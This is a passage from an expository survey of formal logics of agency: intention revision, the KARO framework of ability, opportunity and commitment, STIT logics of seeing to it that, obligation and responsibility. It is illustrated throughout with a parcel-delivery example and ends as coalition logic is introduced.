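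In all these methods, intentions have no influence on strong beliefs, which prevents wishful thinking. Cleaver and Sattar (2007), in *Intention Guided Belief Revision*, argue that intentions should have some influence. An agent can often accommodate new information in several ways, and they think its intentions are a better guide to choosing among these than how much each belief explains, at least in systems whose main task is to act. An agent could reasonably use its intentions to decide which beliefs to check. But rejecting the news about the bridge because it would spoil her plan would not help Ann, since the bridge would still be closed.

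### What the database leaves to the planner

The intentions come from a planner that the theory doesn't describe. The databases contain no goals or desires, so they can't represent why Ann wants the parcel on the train. Each intention is also for a particular action at a particular time, so she can't store the intention to deliver the parcel some time today and fill in the details later. Filling in details later was central to Bratman's account of plans.

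Because the reasons for intentions are missing, the rules also require an agent to keep intentions that no longer serve a purpose. If the customer cancels the order, Ann can still drive at noon and load the parcel at one, so by P3 she must keep both intentions. A designer could make the customer's wanting the parcel a precondition of driving, much as Cohen and Levesque make goals relative to a reason, but would have to foresee each reason. The revision operators provide no way to delete an intention outright, whereas the logic KARO has an explicit "uncommit" action.

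P2 also reverses Bratman's idea that existing plans filter out conflicting options, because a new intention takes priority over everything already in the database. The paper assumes that something else has already checked whether the agent should adopt the new intention. Kinny and Georgeff studied how readily an agent should reconsider its intentions, and that question therefore comes up before the postulates apply.

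The databases also cannot express that an agent would rather not do something. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later, and can afford both only by robbing a bank in between. The intentions are coherent, and Bobby's weak beliefs imply that it will rob the bank. The paper suggests adding the strong belief that Bobby will not rob a bank on any possible future, or removing robbery from its available actions. Either change would prevent the robbery, but would misrepresent it as impossible rather than wrong.

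The 2020 logic also requires the outcome of each action to be certain. It can therefore handle a bridge that closes at eleven, but not the original errand, where the result of driving depends on Ben. Researchers have since extended the approach to uncertain outcomes, using a probabilistic temporal logic, and proved representation theorems for revising both beliefs and intentions in that logic.

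## What separates ability from opportunity?

In the database logic, a single precondition covers everything that must be in place before Ann can drive at noon. She must know how to drive, which is an ability, and the bridge must be open, which gives her the opportunity to use it. If she can't drive, she needs lessons, but if the bridge is closed, she needs another road. A tree of possible futures doesn't show which condition is missing, because in both cases it lacks a branch on which the parcel arrives.

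KARO (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities) has separate operators for ability and opportunity. A group at Utrecht University developed it from the mid-1990s, starting from Robert Moore's combination of dynamic logic with a logic of knowledge. *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, by van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, follows the philosopher Anthony Kenny in treating ability as an agent's physical, mental and moral capacities, and opportunity as something outside the agent, often just the absence of obstacles. Kenny remarks that people acquire abilities with effort but can simply take opportunities until they pass. In KARO an ability must also be reliable, so a learner who once got a van across the bridge by luck doesn't have the ability to do it.

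### From ability to intention

KARO takes the formulas ⟨a⟩p and [a]p from dynamic logic. It adds Know p, which obeys S5; Wish p, for what the agent would like to be true; and Able a, for what the agent is capable of doing. Agents can combine actions into sequences, choose between them with "if" and "else", and repeat them with "while".

In the basic logic, an action has at most one outcome in any world. Driving had two outcomes in the original errand, because Ben decided at the same moment whether to open the bridge. To fit the errand into KARO, we can treat the state of the bridge as a fact that Ann may or may not know. Let cross be the action of driving the parcel over the bridge to the station. Crossing has one outcome, in which s is true, if the bridge is open, and no outcome if it is closed.

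Meyer and colleagues use these notions to define six more. In the table, ⊤ stands for any logical truth, so ⟨a⟩⊤ means only that a has an outcome.

| Notion | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Opp a = ⟨a⟩⊤ | Circumstances permit a |
| Practical possibility | PracPoss(a, p) = Able a ∧ Opp a ∧ ⟨a⟩p | The agent has the ability and the opportunity to do a, and p would result |
| Can | Can(a, p) = Know PracPoss(a, p) | The agent knows that it has this practical possibility |
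| Realisability | Real p = PracPoss(a₁; …; aₙ, p) for some basic actions a₁, …, aₙ | Some sequence of the agent's own actions would lead to p |
| Goal | Goal p = ¬p ∧ Wish p ∧ Real p | p is false, wished for and realisable |
| Possible intention | Intend(a, p) = Can(a, p) ∧ Know Goal p | The agent knows that p is its goal and that a would achieve it |

Suppose the parcel is at the depot, Ann wishes it were at the station, and crossing the bridge is the only way to get it there. She knows all this, and she knows whether she can drive. For now, having a licence means being able to drive.

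| Situation | Able cross | Opp cross | PracPoss(cross, s) | Can(cross, s) | Goal s | Intend(cross, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, bridge open, and she knows it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Licence, bridge open, but she doesn't know | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Licence, bridge closed | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| No licence, bridge open | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

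Realisability matches practical possibility here, because there is only one way to deliver the parcel.

The column for goals has some odd consequences. If Ben closes the bridge while Ann is asleep, she loses her goal, although nothing in her mind has changed. In the second row, she has a goal but doesn't know it, because for all she knows the bridge is closed and the delivery isn't realisable. Neither result arises for Rao and Georgeff's agents, whose goals depend on which options they *believe* they have.

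The definitions of Can and Intend use Know, so an agent can't form an intention based on a false belief. For example, Ann can't intend to cross a bridge that she wrongly believes is open. People often do form such intentions, and replacing Know with Bel in both definitions would allow them.

The designer also decides whether a closed bridge removes an opportunity or only a result. With the earlier action drive, which ends with Ann turning back at a closed bridge, she would still have the opportunity to drive. But driving would not bring about s, so she would have no practical possibility of delivering the parcel that way, just as with cross.

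### Choosing goals from a list

In the fuller version of KARO, a goal must also be something the agent has selected. Van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek use this requirement to deal with side effects in *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*. A wish is true in all the worlds the agent finds desirable, so an agent that wishes for the operation still also wishes for the day in hospital. But the agent's selections are a list of formulas, and if only the operation is on the list, only the operation is a goal.

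The drawback is that goals depend on wording. Ann can have the goal that the parcel and her ticket are at the station without having the goal that her ticket and the parcel are at the station.

The list also doesn't rule out conflicts between goals. An agent can't have both p and ¬p as goals, but only because a goal must be false now, and one of the two is always true. Each goal must be realisable on its own, but the agent need not be able to realise them all together. Ann could therefore have one goal that uses up her petrol and another that needs it. Bratman's strong consistency excludes this, so a designer who wanted strong consistency would have to add a constraint.

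### One action after another

Suppose Ann is able to cross the bridge and able to load a parcel onto a train. It is natural to say that she is able to cross and then load the parcel if she is able to cross now and would be able to load it after crossing. If the bridge is closed, however, there is no world in which she has just crossed it, so the logic provides no way to determine what she would be able to do there.

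van Linder and colleagues give two definitions. On the optimistic one, Able(a; b) is equivalent to Able a ∧ [a]Able b. If a can't be carried out, [a]Able b is automatically true, so the agent counts as able to do anything afterwards. The pessimistic definition has ⟨a⟩Able b instead, which is false if a can't be carried out. The definitions agree whenever the agent has the opportunity to do a.

One example is a caged lion that is perfectly capable of eating a zebra but never gets the chance. Under the optimistic definition of ability, the lion is able to eat a zebra and then fly to the moon, while under the pessimistic definition it isn't even able to eat a zebra and then do nothing.

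The paper's reply is that this does little harm, since what matters is practical possibility, which also requires opportunity. The lion has no practical possibility of eating the zebra, whatever it does next. That is a fair defence of Can, Goal and Intend, which all rest on practical possibility. But the distinction was supposed to describe agents like the lion, and the definitions go wrong in exactly the cases where an agent has ability without opportunity, or the reverse. If Ben wants to know whether opening the bridge for Ann would be any use, he needs to know what she would be able to do once she was across.

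They therefore suggest a repair. The model assigns every action a hypothetical outcome, even when the action can't be carried out, and we check the second ability there. Suppose the bridge is closed and Ann can drive a van but can't fly a plane:

| Definition | Able to cross, then fly a plane? | Able to cross, then do nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | yes | yes |
| Pessimistic | no | no |
| With a hypothetical outcome | no, provided that crossing wouldn't make her a pilot | yes |

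The repair gives the right answers, but the designer has to supply the hypothetical outcomes. The simplest assumption is that agents keep the abilities they have now. This fails when the first action would affect the second. If Ann can drive, and a bottle of whisky is locked in a cupboard, she would count as able to drink the whole bottle and then drive. To avoid such cases, the designer must state what each action would have led to in circumstances where it was impossible.

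The choice of definition matters more when actions are repeated. Suppose Ann is told to keep crossing the bridge until the parcel is at the station. In KARO, she is able to do this only if some finite number of rounds would be enough, because no agent lasts forever. On the pessimistic definition, she lacks this ability if the bridge is closed, however well she drives. Under that definition, an agent who is able to carry out a loop also has the opportunity to do so, because the ability requires the opportunity for every step before the last. The last step only confirms that the loop's condition has become false, and in KARO an agent has both the ability and the opportunity to confirm whatever is true.

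Practical possibility is easier to break down into steps. An agent can do a and then b with result p exactly when it knows that a would give it the practical possibility of reaching p by b. But after doing a, the agent may no longer know that it has this possibility. To guarantee that it does, a must be "accordant", which means that whatever the agent knows will hold after the action, it still knows once it has acted. Rao and Georgeff needed a similar condition to show that single-minded agents succeed. If Ann crosses in thick fog and ends up unsure where she is, her crossing was not accordant, and she may no longer know that she can load the parcel.

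### Actions that change the agent's mind

Ordinary dynamic logic treats an action as a step from one world to another. This works for crossing the bridge, which moves the parcel, but not for looking at the bridge, which changes only Ann's information. The model represents her information by the links between worlds, so changing her information means changing the model. In KARO, an action therefore leads from one pair of a model and a world in it to another such pair, and either part can change.

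Suppose the bridge is open in w1 and closed in w2, and Ann is in w1 but can't tell which world she is in. When she looks, she stays in w1, but the new model has no links between w1 and w2, so she is now certain that the bridge is open.

van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *An Integrated Modal Approach to Rational Agents*, distinguish four grades of information: what the designer built into the agent, what the agent has observed, what others have told it, and what it assumes by default. Observations are always true and override hearsay and assumptions. If Ann has heard that the bridge is closed and then sees that it is open, she corrects her belief. She also discards everything else that she believed only from hearsay or by default, which seems drastic after one false rumour.

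The grades also affect what agents are able to do. Ben is "morally unable" to tell Ann something he doesn't believe, and she accepts what he says only if she treats him as an authority on the subject. An agent is able to make a default assumption only if it knows it can't observe the answer. For telling and assuming, ability implies opportunity. The paper accepts this for mental actions, though it wouldn't for driving.

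Combining these grades with the definition of Can creates a problem. Can requires knowledge, and in this version "knowledge" means only the built-in information, which never changes, so looking at the bridge would never make it true that Ann can cross it. The obvious remedy is to define Can with observed information, which has the same logical properties as built-in information.

### Making and dropping a commitment

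An agent may have several possible intentions at once. If there were a second bridge, Ann could intend to use either. She settles on one by performing the action commit, which enters a plan in her agenda. Intention therefore comes before commitment in KARO, whereas Cohen and Levesque treat commitment as part of intention. Van Linder and colleagues also reject Cohen and Levesque's view that intending an action means having the goal of having done it. In KARO, the action has to serve some other goal.

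KARO models committing as a simple form of practical reasoning, adapted from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In his version, someone who intends p and thinks they can't achieve p unless they do a will intend to do a. In KARO, a only has to be enough to achieve p. Several plans may then qualify, so the reasoning gives the agent the opportunity to commit to a but doesn't oblige it to.

| Action | Opportunity | Ability | Result |
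|---|---|---|---|
| commit(a) | For some goal p, Intend(a, p) | The agenda is empty | The agent is committed to a |
| uncommit(a) | The agent is committed to a | For no goal p, Intend(a, p) | The agent is not committed to a |

The logic limits an agent to one commitment at a time, mainly because allowing more would require specifying what the agent should do when it is committed to two unrelated actions.

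Suppose Ann knows that the bridge is open and commits to crossing it and then loading the parcel. She knows that she is committed, because her agenda is the same in all the worlds she can't tell apart. She also knows that after crossing she will be committed to loading. While she still knows that this plan would achieve her goal of making the delivery, she has the opportunity to drop the plan but not the ability. She becomes able to drop it if she sees that Ben has closed the bridge, or if the customer cancels and she no longer wishes for the delivery.

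To establish persistence in KARO, one only has to check what the agent currently knows, what she wishes and what is on her agenda, whereas Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals and Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies both refer to later moments. Meyer and colleagues consider KARO's version much more computable. They point out that the agent programming language GOAL matches Cohen and Levesque's logic closely, except that it can't express persistence.

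The commitment is weaker than it looks, however, because Ann is free to drop her plan once she is no longer *certain* that it will work. On the original errand she couldn't commit to crossing, because she didn't know what Ben would do.

Another gap in the formal definition is that an agent can lose a commitment without performing uncommit. Committing updates the agenda only in the present situation and in those Ann reaches by carrying out her plan. If she first stops for coffee, which isn't in the plan, she reaches a situation where the agenda doesn't contain the delivery, so she is no longer committed to it.

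KARO also doesn't require a committed agent to act. It describes what would happen if Ann crossed the bridge, but has no operator for what she actually does next. Van Linder and colleagues name adding one as the main extension still to be made. They also acknowledge John Fox's point that uncommit is a simplification, because it only edits the agenda, while dropping a plan halfway may leave things to undo. If the customer cancels after Ann has crossed, she may have to drive the parcel back.

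### What a program can prove

Van Linder and colleagues give complete axioms for the part of KARO that deals with knowledge, ability and action, under both the optimistic and pessimistic definitions. They tried to use only ordinary proof rules but failed, so their systems include rules with infinitely many premises to handle "while" loops.

A set of formulas might contain "after doing *a* *n* times, *p* holds" for every *n*, together with "repeating *a* for as long as *p* holds comes to an end". These formulas can't all be true, since the repetition would never stop. But any finite selection can be true together, because *p* might become false after more steps than the selection mentions. The contradiction therefore can't be derived from finitely many premises. It can be derived using the rules with infinitely many premises, but no program can check such a proof premise by premise.

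These axioms don't cover wishes, goals or commitments. In *A Decidable Dynamic Logic for Agents with Motivational Attitudes*, Schmidt and Tishkovsky describe full KARO as purely semantic and note that nobody knew whether it could be axiomatised. They drop goals, selections and realisability (which is awkward because it ranges over all sequences of basic actions). They keep ability, wishes and commitment, and allow actions with several possible outcomes. The resulting logic has complete axioms with ordinary rules, and an algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable. This satisfiability problem is at least as hard as any in EXPTIME and lies within 2EXPTIME. Schmidt and Tishkovsky call the basic decision procedure useless in practice because it takes so much computation.

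The simplification also removes KARO's explanation of why commitments persist. In KARO, a commitment persists because the agent is unable to drop it, but one of the new axioms makes every agent able to uncommit from any action at any time. The axioms don't guarantee that agents know their own commitments. Schmidt and Tishkovsky list this as a natural principle to add, but leave open whether the logic would remain decidable with it.

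In *Reasoning about Agents in the KARO Framework* (2001), Hustadt, Dixon and colleagues propose two proof methods for a core of KARO. One translates formulas into first-order logic, for which powerful automated provers already exist. In *Verification within the KARO Agent Theory* (2006), the same group still works with the core but suggests ways to extend each method to more of the framework.

### Other agents, and where abilities come from

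KARO can describe several agents, but mostly one action at a time. The formula ⟨open⟩_Ben ⟨cross⟩_Ann s means that Ben can open the bridge, after which Ann can cross it and s will be true. But s is not realisable for Ann, because only her own actions count towards realisability. So on KARO's definition she can't have the delivery as a goal if she needs Ben to open the bridge first, even if he would gladly do it. Aldewereld, van der Hoek and Meyer (2004) call the framework's reasoning about other agents' actions "somewhat limited" and extend the framework to cooperation.

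van der Hoek and colleagues mention an extension with two kinds of choice. If the agent chooses between two actions, it is enough that one of them gives the result it wants. If its surroundings choose, both must. Ben's choice in the original errand is of the second kind, so Ann could count on delivering the parcel only if she would succeed whether or not he opened the bridge.

A more basic limitation is that KARO doesn't explain abilities. The designer of a model specifies which basic actions the agent is able to perform in each world. Suppose a court suspends Ann's licence. She can still drive as well as before, but she would never break the law. Since abilities include moral capacities, one designer might remove driving from Ann's abilities, while another might keep it and treat the suspension as a missing opportunity. The logic works equally well either way. If Ann is unable to drive in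 a model, the model doesn't show whether she never learned or has scruples. Driving lessons can lead to a world where she is able to drive, but only because the designer has given her that ability there.

Other logics of ability, by Mark Brown and Dag Elgesem, don't name actions. Their basic formula means that the agent is able to bring about p, without specifying how. These logics don't need a list of abilities, but they also can't represent how the ability to carry out a plan depends on the abilities needed for its steps, which is what KARO was designed to study.

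## What does it mean for an agent to see to it that something happens?

KARO can express what would result if Ann crossed the bridge, but not that she is crossing it. STIT ("seeing to it that") logics start from what agents actually do. The formula [Ann]s means that Ann sees to it that the parcel is at the station. The brackets now contain an agent instead of an action, and the formula does not specify how she does it.

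In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (1991), Nuel Belnap traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something so or not so. Belnap and Michael Perloff developed the modern version in 1988 as an alternative to the dominant view among philosophers, which treats actions as events. Belnap objects that this view concentrates on sentences like "Jones buttered the toast" and neglects longer ones that depend on them, such as "Jones refrained from buttering the toast". He thinks part of the trouble is that events, unlike sentences, have no negations. Because [Jones]b ("Jones sees to it that b") is a sentence, we can negate it, say that it ought to be true, or ask whether Jones saw to *that*.

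### Choices among histories

As in Rao and Georgeff's logic, the future is a tree of histories. At each moment, an agent's choices partition the histories that pass through that moment, so each of these histories belongs to exactly one choice. Choosing rules out the histories in the agent's other choices but usually doesn't determine which of the remaining ones comes about. An agent may have only one choice, which contains every history through that moment. Belnap suggests that most of us are in this position most of the time, and certainly when we are asleep.

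Suppose only one step is left before Ann's train leaves. She drives or waits while Ben opens or closes the bridge, which gives four histories:

| History | Ann | Ben | Is the parcel at the station afterwards? | Who sees to this result alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | drives | opens | yes | nobody |
| h2 | drives | closes | no | Ben |
| h3 | waits | opens | no | Ann |
| h4 | waits | closes | no | Ann and Ben, each separately |

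Ann's choices are {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, and Ben's are {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. The last column uses the simplest STIT operator, the Chellas operator. [Ann]φ is true at a moment on a history if φ is true at that moment on every history in the choice Ann makes there. On h1, [Ann]X s is false because Ann's choice includes h2, where the parcel doesn't arrive. [Ben]X s is also false on h1 because Ben's choice includes h3, where the parcel doesn't arrive either. But on h2, Ben sees to it that the parcel doesn't arrive, because it doesn't arrive on h2 or h4, the two histories in his choice.

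A group's choice consists of the histories that its members' choices have in common. On h1 the pair's choice is {h1}, so [Ann, Ben]X s is true, and the pair sees to the delivery although neither agent does so alone. On h2 the pair also sees to the failure, even though Ben's choice was enough to ensure it. In this sense, a group sees to whatever any of its members sees to.

We add E, "on some possible future", to express what Ann *can* see to. E [Ann] X s is false and E [Ann] X ¬s is true, so she can prevent the delivery but can't guarantee it. With a group in the brackets, the same combination translates the next-step operator of alternating-time temporal logic. Unlike KARO, this combination doesn't distinguish ability from opportunity. Ann would lack the choice to drive in the same way if she had no licence or if the road to the bridge were blocked.

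### Undivided histories and independent agents

An agent can't choose between histories that haven't separated yet. In the original two-step errand, Ann can't choose now to drive at both steps, because the histories where she drives at the second step and those where she waits still share the next moment. She can plan to drive twice, but the plan doesn't rule out any histories yet.

Choices must also be independent. However we pick one choice for each agent, at least one history must belong to all of those choices. Belnap calls this condition "Something Happens". It means that no agent can remove another's choice at the moment the other makes it. If Ben can close the bridge in the same step, then Ann can't have crossing it as a choice, since no history contains both the closing and the crossing, but she can have setting off towards it as a choice.

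Given independence, Ann sees to it that Ben sees to φ, written [Ann][Ben]φ, exactly when φ is settled, that is, true on every history through the present moment, whatever either of them does. Suppose [Ann][Ben]φ is true on h1. Ann's choice there contains h1 and h2, so Ben sees to φ on both. He opens the bridge on h1 and closes it on h2, and these two choices together cover all four histories, so φ is true on all four.

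Allowing more time doesn't change this. Whatever Ann guarantees about the next moment is settled once that moment arrives, because the histories that pass through it were undivided when she chose. She can see to it that Ben is able to open the bridge by bringing him the key, but she can't see to it that he opens it while he is still free not to. This seems right if we want to hold Ben responsible for what he does. It also means Ann can't see to a delivery by courier if the courier could still refuse, although we would often say that she had the parcel delivered.

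### Things that were going to happen anyway

The train leaves after this step on all four histories. If t means "the train has left", then [Ann]X t is true, even if she spends the whole step waiting at the depot. In the same way, she sees to it that one plus one is two. The deliberative operator avoids this with a negative condition:

[Ann dstit]φ = [Ann]φ ∧ ¬A φ

A φ means that φ is settled, and Ann deliberatively sees to φ only if φ is false on at least one history through the moment. [Ann dstit]X t is therefore false. Horty and Belnap (1995) compare the operator with earlier ones in *The deliberative stit*. Despite the operator's name, Ann need not have deliberated about φ or intended it. For example, when she drives, she deliberatively sees to it that petrol burns, because none would burn if she waited.

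The negative condition also makes it possible to define refraining. In an example of Belnap's, you did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but you didn't see to your "failure" to do so either. The Chellas operator can't distinguish refraining from merely not seeing to something, because it obeys S5, so anyone who doesn't see to φ automatically sees to it that they don't see to φ. With the deliberative operator, [Ann dstit]¬[Ann dstit]φ is true only if Ann doesn't see to φ but has another choice by which she would. Ann therefore refrains from burning petrol when she waits, but she can't refrain from hanging the moon, because she has no choice by which she would hang it.

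An agent who deliberatively sees to something doesn't always see to its consequences. As Belnap points out, a nurse who sees to the bandaging of an injured man doesn't thereby see to his being injured. This doesn't solve the side-effect problem, though, because the agent still sees to every consequence that wasn't already settled. If I see to the operation, I also see to the day in hospital, unless I was going to spend the day there anyway.

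Under Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the achievement operator, an agent has seen to it that φ if an earlier choice by the agent guaranteed that φ would hold now, and φ was not already guaranteed before that choice. After h2, for example, Ben *has seen* to it that the parcel is not at the station. This definition is more complicated because it compares moments that occur at the same time on different histories.

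### Axioms, and the trouble with groups

Ming Xu's axioms for the Chellas operator, without temporal operators, are short when put into words:

- "It is settled that" obeys S5, and so does "Ann sees to it that", for every agent.
- Every agent sees to whatever is settled.
- If each agent can see to something, they can all do so at once.

The last axiom expresses independence. Since the deliberative operator can be defined from the Chellas operator and A, the axioms cover it too. In *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) show that with two or more agents the Chellas logic doesn't need a separate symbol for "settled", because [Ann][Ben] already has that meaning. They also prove that satisfiability is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more, with either operator.

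Groups make the problem much harder. In *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) prove that group STIT is undecidable and has no finite list of axioms, using earlier results that apply to three or more agents. To see why the third agent matters, suppose Carol controls the signals at the station. The joint choices are then cells in a three-dimensional table, with one axis for each agent. [Ann] keeps Ann's position fixed and ranges over the other two axes, while [Ben, Carol] keeps Ben's and Carol's positions fixed and ranges only along Ann's axis. Operators that move along one axis at a time form a logic called S5³, which logicians already knew to be undecidable. With only two agents, [Ben] is enough to range along Ann's axis alone, because Ben is the only other agent.

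*Fixing Group STIT* (Khaitovich, 2023) suggests limiting which sets of agents count as groups. If there are few enough groups, the logic becomes decidable and has a finite list of axioms. The restriction also answers the philosophical objection that an arbitrary set of people doesn't act as a collective. But the groups we would recognise as collectives may not be few enough to give the logic these properties.

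Another option is to keep only the group of all agents. Rong and Ding (2025) do this in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, using a logic with "next", "until" and an obligation operator for each agent. They prove that the logic is decidable and give complete axioms, which settles a question Ciuni and Lorini had raised about temporal STIT on models of this kind.

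### Knowingly and intentionally

In the logics so far, an agent can see to something without knowing it. Abarca's *Logics of responsibility* uses a standard example from the philosophy of action, in which I turn on a light at night and so alert a burglar I don't know about. I have seen to it that the burglar is alerted, but not knowingly.

Jan Broersen studies knowingly doing in a version called XSTIT, where seeing to something always takes one step. [Ann xstit]φ means that Ann now sees to it that φ holds in the next state, whereas [Ann]φ requires φ to be true already. Ann knowingly sees to φ if Know [Ann xstit]φ is true. Here Know covers what she is doing as well as what the world is like, so on h1 she can know that she is driving. Meyer and colleagues list three principles that one might add:

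- An agent can't know what another agent is seeing to at the same moment, unless it is settled that the other agent sees to it.
- If an agent knows that something will hold in the next state, it knows that it is seeing to it.
- If an agent knowingly sees to something, it will know in the next state that it is true.

The second principle holds even for the train, absurd as that sounds, because XSTIT has no negative condition and Ann therefore "sees to" whatever is settled. The principle does rule out Ann knowing that the parcel will arrive. Even if Ben has promised to open the bridge, she could at most believe it. The third principle resembles KARO's requirement that actions be accordant, and it doesn't hold for every action. For example, if I knowingly take a pill that puts me to sleep at once, I won't know that I am asleep.

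Caroline Semmling and Heinrich Wansing add belief, desire and intention to Chellas's logic, and assume very little about how these attitudes behave. They represent each attitude by a collection of sets of worlds, as Su and co-workers do for preference. An agent can't intend both φ and ¬φ, but Meyer and colleagues show that three intentions can still conflict. Ann can intend to deliver the parcel, intend to burn petrol if she delivers it, and intend to burn no petrol. Any two of these intentions can be fulfilled together, but not all three. The problem of the day in hospital also arises here, because an agent that intends something also intends whatever logically follows from it. And since no principle connects the attitudes with the STIT operators, intending to see to something has no effect on what the agent sees to.

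On Abarca's definition, an agent intentionally sees to φ if it sees to φ and has a present intention to see to φ. That excludes my alerting the burglar, since I had no intention of alerting anyone. But the definition only requires the intention and the action to occur together. It doesn't require the agent to act *because* of the intention, and that connection is missing in the story of the man who accidentally ran over his uncle.

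### What an agent ought to do

STIT has probably contributed most to theories of obligation, where it matters who is to do something. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, separates what an agent ought to do from what ought to be the case about the agent's actions, and he developed the theory further in a 2001 book. Suppose a delivery is worth 10, a wasted drive −1, and waiting at the depot 0. Ann drives on the best history, h1, so it ought to be that Ann drives, but it doesn't follow that she ought to drive. Horty compares her choices separately for each thing Ben might do. Driving is better if he opens the bridge (10 against 0) and worse if he closes it (−1 against 0). Neither choice dominates the other, so she is not obliged to drive or to wait. If a wasted drive were worth 0, driving would be at least as good in both cases and better in one, so she would be obliged to drive.

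This method uses no probabilities. Even if Ben almost always opens the bridge, Ann has no obligation to drive as long as a wasted trip is even slightly worse than not driving. Expected value would handle this case better. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a variant called Expected Act Utilitarianism to state the obligations of programs that learn from rewards. It translates the program's decision problem into a STIT model and counts something as an obligation if the program's optimal policy satisfies it. What the program ought to do therefore depends on the rewards its designers chose. The paper uses STIT mainly as a language for writing obligations down, since the proof of its main theorem doesn't use the machinery specific to STIT.

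Knowledge also affects obligation. Suppose Ann has to take the parcel to a train that leaves from platform 1 or platform 2, and she doesn't know which. If it leaves from platform 1, she *objectively* ought to go there. In Abarca's account, which responds to later work by Horty, she has a *subjective* obligation only if she can knowingly comply with it. She can't, so she has no subjective obligation to go to platform 1, and she has an excuse if she goes to platform 2.

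STIT also helps to sort out the principle that "ought" implies "can". van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, distinguish ten readings of it and give proof systems for the corresponding logics. Four of them give different verdicts on what Ann could be obliged to bring about in the last step:

| Reading of "can" | Condition for an obligation that φ | The parcel arrives | The parcel doesn't arrive | The train leaves |
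|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | E φ | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Ability | E [Ann]φ | ruled out | allowed | allowed |
| Ability and opportunity | E [Ann]φ ∧ E ¬φ | ruled out | allowed | ruled out |
| Control | E [Ann]φ ∧ E [Ann]¬φ | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

Horty's theory implies only the ability reading, so it allows an obligation to make the train leave even though it will leave anyway. The control reading seems too strong. If the parcel contained stolen goods, this reading would mean that Ann couldn't have a duty to keep it from arriving, simply because she couldn't make it arrive without Ben's help. I think the ability and opportunity reading is the most plausible of the four. Van Berkel and Lyon don't choose between the readings, but their proof systems show which ones imply which others.

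Rong and Ding apply STIT to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of rights. A customer's claim that Ann return the parcel is the same fact as Ann's duty to return it, and one formula expresses both. Hohfeld also describes legal *powers* to change duties. When a buyer accepts an offer, the buyer acquires a duty to pay and the seller a duty to hand over the goods. Rong and Ding express such a power as E [buyer] X φ, where φ describes the new duties. They need X because, in their models, nobody's present action can change what anyone ought to do at that same moment. They acknowledge that the formula describes what the buyer can physically bring about. A buyer locked in a room without a phone may be unable to accept the offer, but still has the legal power to do so.

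### Who is responsible for the outcome?

According to *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), the formal concept of responsibility that researchers discuss most is probably counterfactual responsibility, which roughly means that the agent could have prevented the harm. The paper lists deliberatively seeing to the harm as a separate concept. Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber had already used STIT to define "could have prevented", and Meyer and colleagues state their definition for two agents:

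Ann could have prevented φ = φ ∧ ¬[Ben]φ

In words, φ is true, but Ben's choice alone did not guarantee it. When exactly one of them causes the delivery to fail, as on h2 and h3, that person both saw to the failure and could have prevented it, and the other did neither. On each of the other two histories, one concept applies to both people and the other to neither. Suppose again that the goods are stolen, so the harm is that they arrive. On h1 neither Ann nor Ben alone saw to this, but each could have prevented it. Now suppose the goods are medicine, and Ann waits while Ben closes the bridge. Each of them saw to it that the medicine didn't arrive, but neither could have prevented this, because the other's choice was enough. Under a theory that used only one of these concepts, and applied it only to individuals, nobody would be responsible in one of the two cases. In both cases the pair saw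 to the outcome and could have prevented it, which is a reason to want group operators despite their complexity.

Meyer and colleagues object to the definition because it implies that if Ann could have prevented φ and could have prevented ψ, she could have prevented φ ∧ ψ. In their example, a guard could have stopped prisoner 1 at exit 1 and could have stopped prisoner 2 at exit 2, but not necessarily both.

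I don't think this is a good objection, because "prevented both escapes" is ambiguous. Suppose both prisoners run while the guard is asleep, and an awake guard could have covered only one exit. The guard could have prevented φ ∧ ψ, that *both* prisoners escape, by stopping one of them, but couldn't have prevented φ ∨ ψ, that *at least one* escapes. If we treat the prisoners as a single agent, the definition draws the same distinction. Someone escapes whatever the guard does, so the prisoners see to φ ∨ ψ, but they don't see to φ ∧ ψ.

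Meyer and colleagues' more serious worry is that the definition holds the other agent's choice fixed, whereas they think Ann should have an alternative of her own. One way to require this is to add E [Ann]¬φ to the definition. But if Ann waits at the depot while the bridge is open, this stronger definition implies that she couldn't have prevented the failure, because she could not have *guaranteed* a delivery. Most customers would disagree, since she only had to drive. The original definition therefore seems better for judging afterwards what happened, and the stronger one for deciding in advance what to make Ann answerable for.

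Lorini and Schwarzentruber use their definition to analyse regret. Ann regrets φ if she wants φ to be false and knows that she could have prevented it. If she waits and the parcel misses the train, she can regret this after learning that the bridge was open, but she can only be disappointed if she learns that it was closed.

Abarca combines agency, knowledge, intention and obligation in a single logic of responsibility. The logic distinguishes causal, informational and motivational responsibility, as Broersen does, and divides each into an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions. I am causally responsible for alerting the burglar, but not informationally or motivationally. The agent's obligations then determine whether it deserves praise or blame, and how much. If Ann ought to have driven, she is more to blame when she knowingly waits so that the medicine will miss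 the train than when she believes that there is no parcel to deliver.

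## What can a group of agents guarantee whatever the others do?

In STIT, E [Ann, Ben] X s means that Ann and Ben have a joint choice that guarantees the parcel will be at the station at the next moment. Other researchers reached almost the same notion through game theory and the checking of computer systems. Their logics leave out what agents are actually doing and describe only what each coalition can guarantee. A coalition can be a single agent or have no members. In the basic versions, every agent sees the current state completely.

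### Coalition Logic

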